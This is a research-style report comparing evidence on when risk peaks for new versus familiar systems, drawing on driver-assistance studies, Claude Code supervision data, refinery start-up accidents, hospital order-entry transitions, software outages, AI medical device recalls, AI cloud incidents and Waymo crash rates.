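The AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, makes it possible to compare new and experienced users on real roads. It used recordings of 30 owners, who drove their own cars for about a year, and 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks. All the cars had systems that could control speed and steering at the same time, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road. The researchers compared driving with both systems on and driving with both available but off.

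| | Owners, about one year | Borrowers, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary tasks, such as using a phone | Odds 50% higher with systems on | More likely when driving manually |
| Speeding, systems on and off | 11% and 17.5% of samples | 19% and 16% of samples |
| Safety-critical events, systems on and off | 45 and 92 | 24 and 30 |
| Event rate, adjusted for exposure | No significant difference | Significantly higher with systems on |

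The owners behaved as complacency research would predict. Their odds of doing something that took their eyes or hands off driving were 80% higher with the systems on, and they looked away from the road more often and for longer. The borrowers paid more attention with the systems on, but they were the only group that had a higher rate of safety-critical events when using them. The researchers suggest that borrowers may have been in a "novelty" phase, trying out what the systems could do.

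This is some of the best evidence that inexperience has its own dangers, because it is adjusted for exposure and based on events on the road rather than attitudes. It also doesn't fit the idea that new users' caution keeps them safe. But the two groups also had different cars, and the borrowers had received detailed training, while the owners had no formal introduction. Training should have made the borrowers safer, so it probably doesn't explain their higher event rate with the systems on, but it could explain why they were less distracted.

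The owners' result is also less reassuring than it seems. Even if the events were independent, counts of 45 and 92 leave the ratio of the two rates uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, so a moderate increase in risk could have gone undetected. Secondary tasks did not significantly affect the rate of safety-critical events in either group, so the study does not show a link between the owners' distraction and harm. A stronger design would follow the same drivers from their first week through their second year.

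### How experience changes the supervision of coding agents

The largest body of usage data on AI agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. By default, users have to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

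Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. Users made about 32% of interruptions to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had nothing to do with errors, such as when users already had what they needed. The data also don't include how many harmful actions each group let through, so they can't show which group supervises better.

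Users may exercise little supervision when they click "approve". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research in which users approved permission requests without much attention. If new users often do this, moving to automatic approval removes less scrutiny than the jump from 20% to 40% implies. It still removes the user's chance to refuse, which matters for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

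The trend may also partly reflect which users kept using the agent. The curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Developers who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it well before that point, which would shift the average towards automatic approval even if no individual changed their habits. This is the same mixture effect, among users instead of installations. Some of the shift may also come from people learning how to change the default setting.

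People were also less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of the individual tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but in 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that this may be because approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks and because experienced users bring more of the complex ones. Claude rated both the complexity and the human involvement, and Anthropic couldn't see any review outside its service.

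Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and sorts them by how much the user seemed to know about the task, as distinct from the tool. A typical prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' ended in a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for users at other levels of expertise.

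Part of this gap may be circular, because Claude judged expertise from the transcripts, and one sign it looked for was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session in which the user spots a mistake is therefore more likely both to be classed as an expert's and to end well. Even so, the results suggest that a long run of unapproved actions is poor evidence of carelessness, since people who understand the work may delegate more and still notice when it goes wrong. A newcomer to the subject will probably remain a weak supervisor even after hundreds of sessions.

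### Errors of inexperience and errors of familiarity

Inexperienced users tend to misjudge what a system can do. They rely on it outside its limits, test it in situations where a mistake has consequences, bring expectations from other tasks and have trouble recovering when it fails. Experienced users are more likely to miss failures, because they look away, forget limits that have never affected them or approve in advance what they used to check. The riskiest case is probably an incompatible update, after which they misjudge the system as beginners do but remain confident.

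Users' inexperience supports the view that risk is highest early, and the complacency that comes with familiarity supports the view that risk grows with a system's age, but the two effects need not cancel out. The effect of complacency is limited because nobody can miss more than all of a system's errors. A reviewer who misses 25% of errors at launch and later stops checking altogether lets through four times the share. If repairs have meanwhile cut the system's errors to a tenth, 60% fewer harmful errors get through than at launch. Complacency could make an old system riskier than a new one only if the system had improved little, if drift had undone the improvement, or if its errors had become more serious.

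Laboratory tasks probably exaggerate some of these effects and understate others. Participants practise for minutes or hours and face no real consequences. Failures must also be frequent enough for researchers to measure detection, whereas a professional monitor may wait months for a serious one, so attention could decline more at work. But professionals also have procedures, colleagues and alarms to help them, although too many alarms can cause problems. Some professionals have no job except monitoring. Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when participants only had to monitor, but a half-hour session provides little evidence about the eighth hour of a shift.

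Professional supervision also involves more than spotting a failure on a screen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers begin overseeing coding agents while still configuring them and planning the work, then continue with repeated checks. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers watched experienced developers supervise agents on their own coding tasks in 40-minute sessions. Both studies are closer to real work than the flight simulation, but they describe how experienced people supervise at one point in time. The missing study would follow the same professionals from a system's first day through several updates, plant known errors in its output, and record how many they catch.

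## Records of start-ups and changes outside AI

Refineries, hospitals and software companies have started up and changed complicated systems many times, and some of them record what goes wrong. These records count explosions, deaths and outages, whereas most of the research on supervisors measures attention or trust. The records usually give less reliable information about how many start-ups or changes there were in total, which makes incident rates hard to calculate.

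### Accidents when plants start up

Safety engineers often say that half of all accidents at refineries and chemical plants happen during start-up, shutdown and other infrequent operations. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, credits the figure in its *Safety Digest* to a 2010 study of the refining industry. That study is a magazine article, Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, in which two ExxonMobil engineers describe a method for checking procedures. They write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in these infrequent operations but has more than half of its incidents then, and they cite work that a consultant called Duguid published in 1998.

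*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) reports that the plant was not in normal operation in 45% of the 1,000 incidents in the database. The share ranged from 37% to 50% depending on the period. These figures don't account for operating hours, so they don't establish how much riskier an hour of start-up is than an hour of normal operation.

To get a relative rate, one also needs the share of time. If a share $s$ of incidents falls in periods that fill a share $w$ of the time, the rate in those periods is higher than the rate outside them by a factor of

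$$R = \frac{s/w}{(1-s)/(1-w)}$$

$R$ is about 7 with Duguid's 45% and the magazine's 10%, but it would be about 16 if the true share of time were 5%. The danger is probably real in either case, but its size depends on the magazine's figure, which looks like a rule of thumb.

Another popular figure is that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. It comes from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, which relied on a 1992 list of large property losses. The Center also says that most incidents happen during start-up, although start-up is only a small part of a plant's life. These statements are inconsistent if "five times" refers to the rate per hour, because start-up would have to fill at least a sixth of the time to account for half of the incidents. If it means five times as many incidents in total, a plant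 that spent 10% of its time starting up would have an hourly rate 45 times as high during start-up as during normal operation.

Insurance records give a more detailed picture. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, examined 100 fires and explosions between 1996 and 2015 that each cost more than $50 million. They separated failures of pipes, vessels and seals, which were mostly due to corrosion, from all other losses. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

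| State of the plant | Failures of pipes, vessels and seals | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 31 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 |
| Non-routine operations, such as start-up | 8 | 22 |
| Abnormal or unplanned operation | 3 | 14 |

The losses in the left-hand column largely reflect ageing, since corrosion takes time, and most came without warning on ordinary days. In the right-hand column are losses that arose when people were doing something unusual. Start-up accounted for 19 of the 100 losses. Age and change both contributed to eight of these, in which pipes, vessels or seals failed because changing conditions exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed while the plant ran steadily.

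None of these figures separates a new plant's first start-up from later restarts. Refineries run for decades and restart their units after every major overhaul, so most of the start-ups in the records are probably restarts. The figures are therefore better evidence that change raises risk than that risk is highest when a system is new.

### The Texas City start-up

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack and its vapour ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

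The unit wasn't new, and its operators had started it up 18 times in the previous five years. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the written procedure told them to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet, the middle of the level gauge's range. In practice they filled it higher, because they knew too little liquid could damage a furnace. In 15 of the 19 start-ups, including the last, the level rose past the top of the gauge. Managers hadn't corrected the procedure or investigated any of the earlier start-ups.

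The procedure also didn't cover stopping halfway, which the night crew did, leaving the day crew a one-line log entry. Supervisors had put off repairing the faulty gauge until after the start-up because the schedule was too tight. Shortly before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the actual level was 158 feet. A separate alarm failed to go off. The control system displayed the flow into and out of the unit on different screens, which made the imbalance easy to miss.

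One person was operating the control board for three units. BP estimated that this took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily, which left little time for a start-up. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days straight and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The supervisor who knew the unit had left because of a family emergency, and the one who remained had no experience with it. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for start-ups. Budget cuts had reduced the site's training staff from 28 to 8, and the operators had no simulator for practising rare situations.

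Some of these weaknesses matter much more during a start-up than on an ordinary day. A crew just large enough for steady operation is too small when the work suddenly increases. The shutdown had caused the long run of shifts, so the crew were already tired when the hardest part of the job began. An AI team can be in a similar position if it works long hours to meet a release date and then has to watch the new system closely.

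However, the board operator had six years of experience at the controls, including four start-ups in the last five years, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the accident. Operators had learned from experience to fear a low level, but a high level had never led to disaster. Their experience had made them more confident in a dangerous habit, much as drivers forget the limits of cruise control that they never encounter.

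A single case like Texas City can't show how much each condition added to the risk. Other tired and understaffed crews have presumably completed start-ups safely, but investigators don't write detailed reports about those.

### Management of change and the pre-startup safety review

Process plants have two standard precautions for these periods. Management of change is a procedure for examining a change before making it. In the version that the CSB recommends, a company does the following:

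- It defines safe limits for the process, so that staff can recognise a change that matters.
- Specialists from several fields analyse the hazards.
- Someone senior enough for the level of risk approves the change.
- The company puts the new procedures and limits in writing and trains staff to use them.
- It audits the programme periodically.

Replacing a part with an equivalent one doesn't require this analysis, but changes to staffing or ways of working can. Jarvis and Goddard explicitly include organisational changes in their definition.

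The pre-startup safety review comes later and covers the plant's actual condition. Under BP's policy, a technical team had to verify the equipment, alarms, procedures and training before a unit restarted. The review also required confirmation that all non-essential people had left the area, and senior managers had to authorise the start-up. At Texas City nobody carried out the review, because the responsible safety coordinator didn't realise that it applied. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or around nearby trailers, so clearing the area might have saved them even if the tower had still overfilled.

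Both precautions can end up being done only on paper. At Texas City, a supervisor stopped technicians from testing the alarms because there was no time, then initialled the tests as complete. A management-of-change analysis correctly identified the problem and led to a recommendation in 2001 for a second board operator, but managers didn't act on it for this part of the unit.

A 2008 accident at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia is closer to an AI deployment, because the people supervising the process were using new software and were used to the old version. Bayer was restarting a production unit after replacing a vessel and upgrading the computerised control system when a runaway reaction killed two people. The CSB found that the company hadn't applied its standard pre-startup review to the control system project, hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment, and hadn't trained operators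 adequately on the new system.

A modification can also cause an accident years later. At a Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, engineers added valves so that staff could clean one of two heat exchangers while the other kept running. The valves could also cut an exchanger off from its pressure relief. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports that the company analysed the hazards only after making the change, with a simple checklist that apparently left out switching between exchangers. Another review identified the danger in 2006, but the company's response didn't fully remove it. In 2013, someone let hot water into an exchanger that had stood idle for 16 months and filled with propane. It exploded about three minutes later, killing two people. The explosion came at least seven years after the modification, so a study of failures in the first few months after a change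 would have missed it.

There is little evidence that management of change works. Duguid was disappointed to find that modifications were involved in 8% to 13% of incidents in every period since 1970, with no sign of a decline. But incidents involving modifications could have become rarer without changing that share, if other kinds of incident became rarer at the same pace.

Duguid's figures also suggest that plants have more trouble with unusual operation, which was involved in 45% of incidents, than with new equipment, which was involved in only about 10%. This limits the comparison with AI, because operators have to take a distillation tower through unstable temperatures and pressures to reach normal operation, and switching on a language model involves nothing closely similar.

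### Order-entry systems in hospitals

Hospitals are a closer comparison because they introduce software into professionals' work and record how many patients they treat and how many die. Several studies looked at computerised order entry, in which doctors type orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports on deaths among children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the system went live, 39 of 1,394 children died, and in the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the odds of death were about 3.3 times as high as before.

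They also described how the system could have delayed treatment. Staff could previously order drugs while a child was still on the way, but now they had to wait until the child had arrived and been entered in the system. Entering an order also took longer than writing one by hand. The hospital had also moved drugs from the wards to the central pharmacy, so working practices changed along with the software.

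*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro and colleagues, 2006) compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after it in the paediatric intensive care unit at Seattle's children's hospital, and found no such rise. *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Longhurst and colleagues, 2010) reported a fall in mortality at Stanford's children's hospital.

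*Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record system* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena, 2016) has the strongest design. It compared 17 US hospitals that switched to new electronic records with 399 control hospitals in the same regions. It looked at deaths within 30 days of admission among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

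| Study | Patients | Time covered after the change | Deaths before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Children transferred to Pittsburgh | 5 months | 2.8% and 6.6% |
| Del Beccaro and colleagues | Children in intensive care in Seattle | 13 months | 4.2% and 3.5% |
| Longhurst and colleagues | All inpatients at Stanford's children's hospital | 18 months | 1.0% and 0.7% |
| Barnett and colleagues | Older patients at 17 hospitals | 90 days | 6.7% and 7.2% |

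The small rise in Barnett and colleagues' study was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference from the control hospitals. Readmissions and safety events didn't significantly worsen either.

The single-hospital studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. If the new system had doubled the death rate in Seattle for one month and then had no effect, the average rate over 13 months would have risen by only 8%. With 52 deaths before the change and 45 after, chance could shift the ratio between the two rates by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The Seattle study therefore shows that a lasting rise in the death rate like Pittsburgh's was very unlikely, but it can't rule out a sharp rise limited to the first month.

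Seattle's staff also had ready-made sets of orders for intensive care when the system went live, whereas Pittsburgh's didn't. If this difference in preparation explains the gap, the danger came more from how the Pittsburgh hospital introduced the software than from the software being new.

Other changes at a hospital can also distort a before-and-after comparison there. The Pittsburgh figures compare thirteen months, which cover every season, with only five, so seasonal illness may have contributed to the difference. Stanford's decline could reflect other improvements in care. People are also more likely to write papers about unusual results.

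Barnett and colleagues' study used control hospitals to account for seasons and general trends, so its estimate is probably the most accurate for a typical hospital.

Their average over 17 hospitals can hide one that did badly, and their 90-day window would mostly hide a dangerous first week. Together, the studies suggest that going live isn't usually deadly but that an occasional hospital may get it badly wrong. This resembles the earlier example of 1,000 installations, where all but a few were safe from the start.

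### Outages after software changes

Google's engineers have long said that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down the triggers of outages using thousands of internal reports from 2010 to 2017. New versions of a program ("binary pushes") triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%, for a total of 68%. Changes in user behaviour accounted for 9%, processing pipelines for 6%, and hardware for 2%. Changes by service providers, performance decay and capacity management accounted for 5% each. The categories closest to drift, user behaviour and performance decay, add up to only 14%.

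Whether the 70% means that the period after a change is far more dangerous than other times depends on how much of the total time such periods take up. Suppose a service has 100 outages in 1,000 hours, and 70 of them begin within some fixed time after a change. If these windows take up 100 hours, the rate is 0.7 outages an hour inside them and 0.033 outside, which is 21 times as high. If they take up 600 hours, the rates are 0.117 and 0.075, a ratio of about 1.6. If they take up 700 hours, the rates are equal.

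A company that releases software 20 times a day and counts the hour after each release as a window could spend 83% of its time in these windows. If 70% of its outages occurred in them, outages would be less frequent after changes than at other times.

Google's figure is better evidence than timing alone, because engineers investigated each outage and identified what triggered it. But it doesn't give the risk per change, which also depends on how many changes were made. Seventy outages from 700 changes would be a risk of 10% per change, while 70 from 700,000 would be 0.01%. The trigger also may not be the underlying fault, since an update can expose a bug that has been in the system for years.

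The share varies between companies as well. *Incidents*, an engineer's analysis of outages at their company, attributes about a third of the impact to changes, and about half of that to software deployments. These are shares of impact, while Google's 70% is a share of outages, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the share clearly isn't 70% at every company.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after an incomplete software update. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a setting meant for the new code activated an obsolete function, which sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market. Engineers then rolled back the new code on the other seven servers, which caused the obsolete function to run there too.

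The security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty content file to Windows computers on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike offered customers staged updates for the program itself, but it sent this type of file to everyone at once. The industry usually reduces this risk with a canary, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation.

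### How far these records apply to AI

The organisational problems apply most readily to AI. An AI developer can also staff a team only for normal operation, let documentation fall behind the system, or skip a check because the release date is close. In both the Bayer accident and the Pittsburgh study, people had to work with unfamiliar software when delay or error could have serious consequences. These are plausible reasons for early incidents with AI, despite the technical differences.

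A bad update to a hosted AI service could do much of its harm before engineers withdraw it, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Knight Capital's experience shows that a rollback is not always safe. If an AI agent's memory or tools have changed along with its model, restoring only the old model could produce an untested combination.

Outage records are less informative about harmful answers. Google recommends monitoring error codes and response times for its example web service because these track problems that users notice. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can respond quickly and without an error code. A company may therefore find most of its crashes within minutes of a change and most of its bad advice much later, even if both started with the same update. The 68% figure is for outages, and the share for harmful answers could be higher or lower.

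The records also don't show whether a launch is riskier than a later change, because the plant data mix first start-ups with restarts, Google's figures combine new services with old ones, and the hospital studies each examine one transition. They are fairly convincing evidence that risk can jump when people change an established system.

Barnett and colleagues' design would suit studies of AI well because many hospitals or companies adopt the same tool on different dates, and those that haven't adopted it yet could serve as controls. Researchers could compare harm per patient or per task in the first week, the first three months and the second year, then repeat the comparison after each major update.

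## Incident records of AI services, medical devices and vehicles

Medical device recalls allow a rough version of that comparison for AI, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the date it cleared each device for sale and the date of any recall. Cloud companies keep detailed incident records but publish little about how much people use their services. Driverless car operators must report crashes, and at least one also publishes its mileage, which makes it possible to calculate an incident rate.

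### Recalls of medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for the 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Nearly all had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, under which a maker shows that its product is similar enough to one already on sale and doesn't have to test it on patients first. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the figure for all devices on the same pathway.

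The 43.4% exaggerates how strongly recalls cluster in the first year, because many AI devices were still new when the researchers looked. A device cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by November. Suppose companies recall devices at a constant rate, and researchers have followed 100 devices for one year and another 100 for five. The devices have spent a total of 600 years on the market, including 200 first years, so a third of the recalls would fall in the first year. If the researchers had followed every device for five years, the share would be a fifth. The comparison with other devices may be skewed for the same reason, since it relies on an earlier study of devices from 2008 to 2017, whose late recalls may have had more time to appear.

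Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that had gone without a recall at each age, using a method that avoids this distortion. At every age, it counts only the devices that have been on the market that long, so a one-year-old device affects the first-year figure and then drops out of the calculation. The share without a recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. If $S(t)$ is this share at age $t$, the average yearly rate of first recalls between two ages is

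$$h = \frac{\ln S(t_1) - \ln S(t_2)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

| Time since clearance | Share without a recall at start and end | First recalls per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 100% and 96.6% | 3.5% |
| Second and third years | 96.6% and 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 93.5% and 91.8% | 0.9% |

A device was therefore nearly four times as likely to have its first recall in its first year as in its fourth or fifth. The rates are rough, because at most about 32 devices had a recall in their first year. The calculation also assumes that recent devices resemble older ones; if they are more prone to recalls, they raise the first-year rate without affecting the later ones. The decline may not last, because the published curve falls from about 91% at nine years to 81% at fifteen, or almost 2% a year, although few AI devices are that old.

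The recall rate could have fallen without any device becoming safer. Suppose 9% of the devices have a constant recall rate of 0.45 a year and the other 91% never have a recall. The share without a recall would then be 96.7% after one year, 93.3% after three and 91.9% after five, which is almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found. The rate would fall because bad devices leave the count once they are recalled, like the bad installations in the earlier example. A hospital could still gain by waiting a year before buying, since recalls would have exposed about a third of the bad devices by then.

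Missing tests may explain why some devices are recalled more often than others. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. This fits the idea that new products fail because nobody tried them under realistic conditions, but the odds ratio covers recalls at any age, so it doesn't show that these devices fail particularly early.

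Recalls were even more strongly associated with the type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. Larger sales could also explain the difference, because more users find more faults. The researchers didn't adjust for sales.

The date of a recall shows when a fault was discovered, not when it began, so the yearly rates partly reflect how quickly people find faults. The risk can also continue after a recall. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

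The rates are also per product rather than per patient. A new device may be in only a few hospitals, so a first-year recall often follows relatively little use. The early rate could be even higher relative to the later ones if it were measured per patient. But hospitals may watch a new device more closely, which would lead to earlier recalls even if the device were no riskier when new.

Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement (109) or for delayed or lost functions (44). Another 27 were for physical or biochemical hazards, which may have been unrelated to the AI. The study can't show whether recalls follow updates, because it doesn't measure the time between a device's last modification and its recall, and it excludes software updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

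### Incidents in cloud services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its customers. The researchers classified a selection of severe incidents by hand. The main symptom was degraded performance in 49.8% of these, "deployment failure" in 35.7% and invalid output in 14.5%.

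In this study, "deployment failure" means that something couldn't launch. A customer's fine-tuned model (one given extra training for a particular purpose) might not go live on time, the service might fail to supply computing power or storage, or a request to fine-tune a model might fail. The 35.7% therefore doesn't measure how often systems cause incidents in their early period.

Problems with infrastructure caused 27.2% of the incidents, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' use of the service 14.1% and operator errors 12.7%. The infrastructure problems included worn-out processors, and a faulty processor can make a model give users gibberish even when its weights haven't changed.

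Configuration updates caused 6.4% of the incidents, and engineers ended 15.2% of all incidents with a rollback. Both shares are far below the 68% of outages that Google traced to new program versions and configuration changes. This may be largely because Google classified outages by their trigger, while Chen and colleagues classified incidents by the underlying fault. A bug that arrived with a new update would count as a new version at Google and as a code bug at Microsoft. Engineers can also repair a bad update without rolling it back, so the 15.2% probably understates how often a change caused an incident.

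The number of incidents in the study was nearly ten times as high after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as during the period of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the millions of new users, but they don't give usage figures, so the incident rate could also have risen.

The researchers compared generative AI services, almost half of which were still in development or preview, with Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers took about 1.7 times as long to deal with an incident in the generative AI services, and people, rather than monitoring software, reported a larger share of the incidents. These differences are consistent with early problems, but the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of incidents from both groups, so they can't say whether the newer services failed more often.

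Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models:

| Cause | Incidents | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | Misconfigured deployment templates, faulty machines |
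| Model configuration | 25 | Wrong or missing message headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 6 | Rollout problems, misconfigured alerts |

About a third of the six operational failures, or two incidents, occurred in rollout windows, when engineers were releasing a change. More of the 156 incidents probably began with a change but were counted in other categories, because the scheme allowed only one cause per incident. About 8 came from misconfigured deployment templates and about 20 from faulty headers, which Ranganathan and colleagues partly link to deployments. If all of these followed a change, the total would be about 30 incidents, or 19%.

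Timeouts and exhausted resources accounted for about 42% of all incidents. These depend on how heavily people use the service, and the volume of text it generated grew by 27% over the three months. A launch can overload a service by bringing in many users at once, but a successful product can also become overloaded years later. Operators can prepare for overload at launch by adding capacity or limiting the number of users.

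Neither study sorts incidents by the time since a launch or update, so neither can show whether incidents become less frequent as a service ages. Both deal mainly with services that were slow or unavailable. Only about 5 of the 156 incidents involved invalid output, so, like Google's outage records, these incidents provide little evidence about harmful answers.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, focus more on wrong answers. They collected 150 incidents in systems that combine a model with other parts, such as a search index or software tools. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so a computer can compare meanings. The job didn't update the part that encoded users' questions, so the system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

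Paul and Nandy call this "index drift" and attribute 10.7% of the incidents to it. Another 5.3% came from "schema drift", in which a tool changes the format of its data. These failures often start when someone modifies a component, even if the team running the AI system doesn't know about it. The word "drift" suggests gradual decay, so readers could mistake these failures for evidence that systems get worse with age. The collection can't show how common such failures are, because 97 of the incidents come from open-source projects and the other 53 from a few unnamed organisations.

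### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and says they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* describes early figures covering about 22 million miles, in which Waymo's crash rate was 73% below the human rate. Both this percentage and the later one are cumulative, so the later one includes these miles. If the human crash rate used for comparison had stayed the same, Waymo's rate would have fallen by more than a third, from 27% of the human rate over the first 22 million miles to about 17% over the next 249 million, as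 expected with reliability growth.

The change in cities could explain some of that fall, since the early figures covered only Phoenix and San Francisco. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that human drivers in Phoenix have about 1.98 injury crashes per million miles. That is little more than half the average for all five cities. As Waymo drives a smaller share of its miles in Phoenix, its overall percentage can improve even if its cars drive no better anywhere. The improvement also seems to have levelled off, since the trade newsletter EVWire gives the same 82% for the data up to March 2026.

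Figures for individual cities are a better test of whether entering a new place raises the risk. The table combines mileage for June 2025 from the trade site EVMagz with Waymo's mileage for June 2026. The last column comes from the comparison on Waymo's website in September 2026, which may cover a slightly shorter period.

| City | Million miles by June 2025 | Million miles by June 2026 | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
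|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.4 | 92.1 | 72% fewer |
| San Francisco area | 29.9 | 82.4 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 16.5 | 67.1 | 62% fewer |
| Austin | 3.2 | 21.1 | 79% fewer |
| Atlanta | Not listed | 8.6 | 86% fewer |

Compared with local human drivers, Waymo has a better safety record in Austin and Atlanta than in Phoenix, where it has driven the most. This suggests that entering a new city does not bring a large and lasting increase in risk. But Atlanta's result depends on very few crashes. At the average human rate, 8.6 million miles there would bring about 33 injury crashes, so 86% fewer means Waymo had about five. With so few, the true reduction could be less than two thirds.

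Cumulative figures would also hide a short early peak, and the 13-month average in the Seattle hospital study could do the same. If a city had 3 injury crashes per million miles over the first million miles and 0.6 over the next 20 million, the published rate would be only 0.71.

One independent study did find a worse result in a new city. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, compared crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but 4% higher in Austin. Either chance or an early peak that faded as Waymo gained experience there would fit both this result and the later figure of 79% fewer injury crashes. The study counted 64 driverless crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles. At that rate, a city with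 two million miles would have two or three crashes, and one or two more would completely change its result. The two comparisons also use different kinds of crashes, which can greatly affect the result. In San Francisco, Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in the institute's study but 90% fewer injury crashes in the company's own.

Raw crash counts can mislead when a service grows. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell, and that most of the crashes were minor. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the city in the year to June 2026, three times its total there before that year.

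Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, according to some critics, comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a serious objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than people, but it matters less for changes over time, because Waymo's cars have had advanced sensors throughout. In the same article, David Harkey, the institute's president, warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, which bears more directly on early risk.

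Crash rates can also miss problems that a company acts on before they cause crashes. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars operated around construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star notes that federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

There is less evidence about other operators. The institute had mileage only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate rates for Tesla or any other company to see whether they follow the same pattern. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per million autonomous miles in California fell by an average of 0.023 a month between December 2020 and November 2024, but a trend of that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.27$). The raw number of incidents barely changed.

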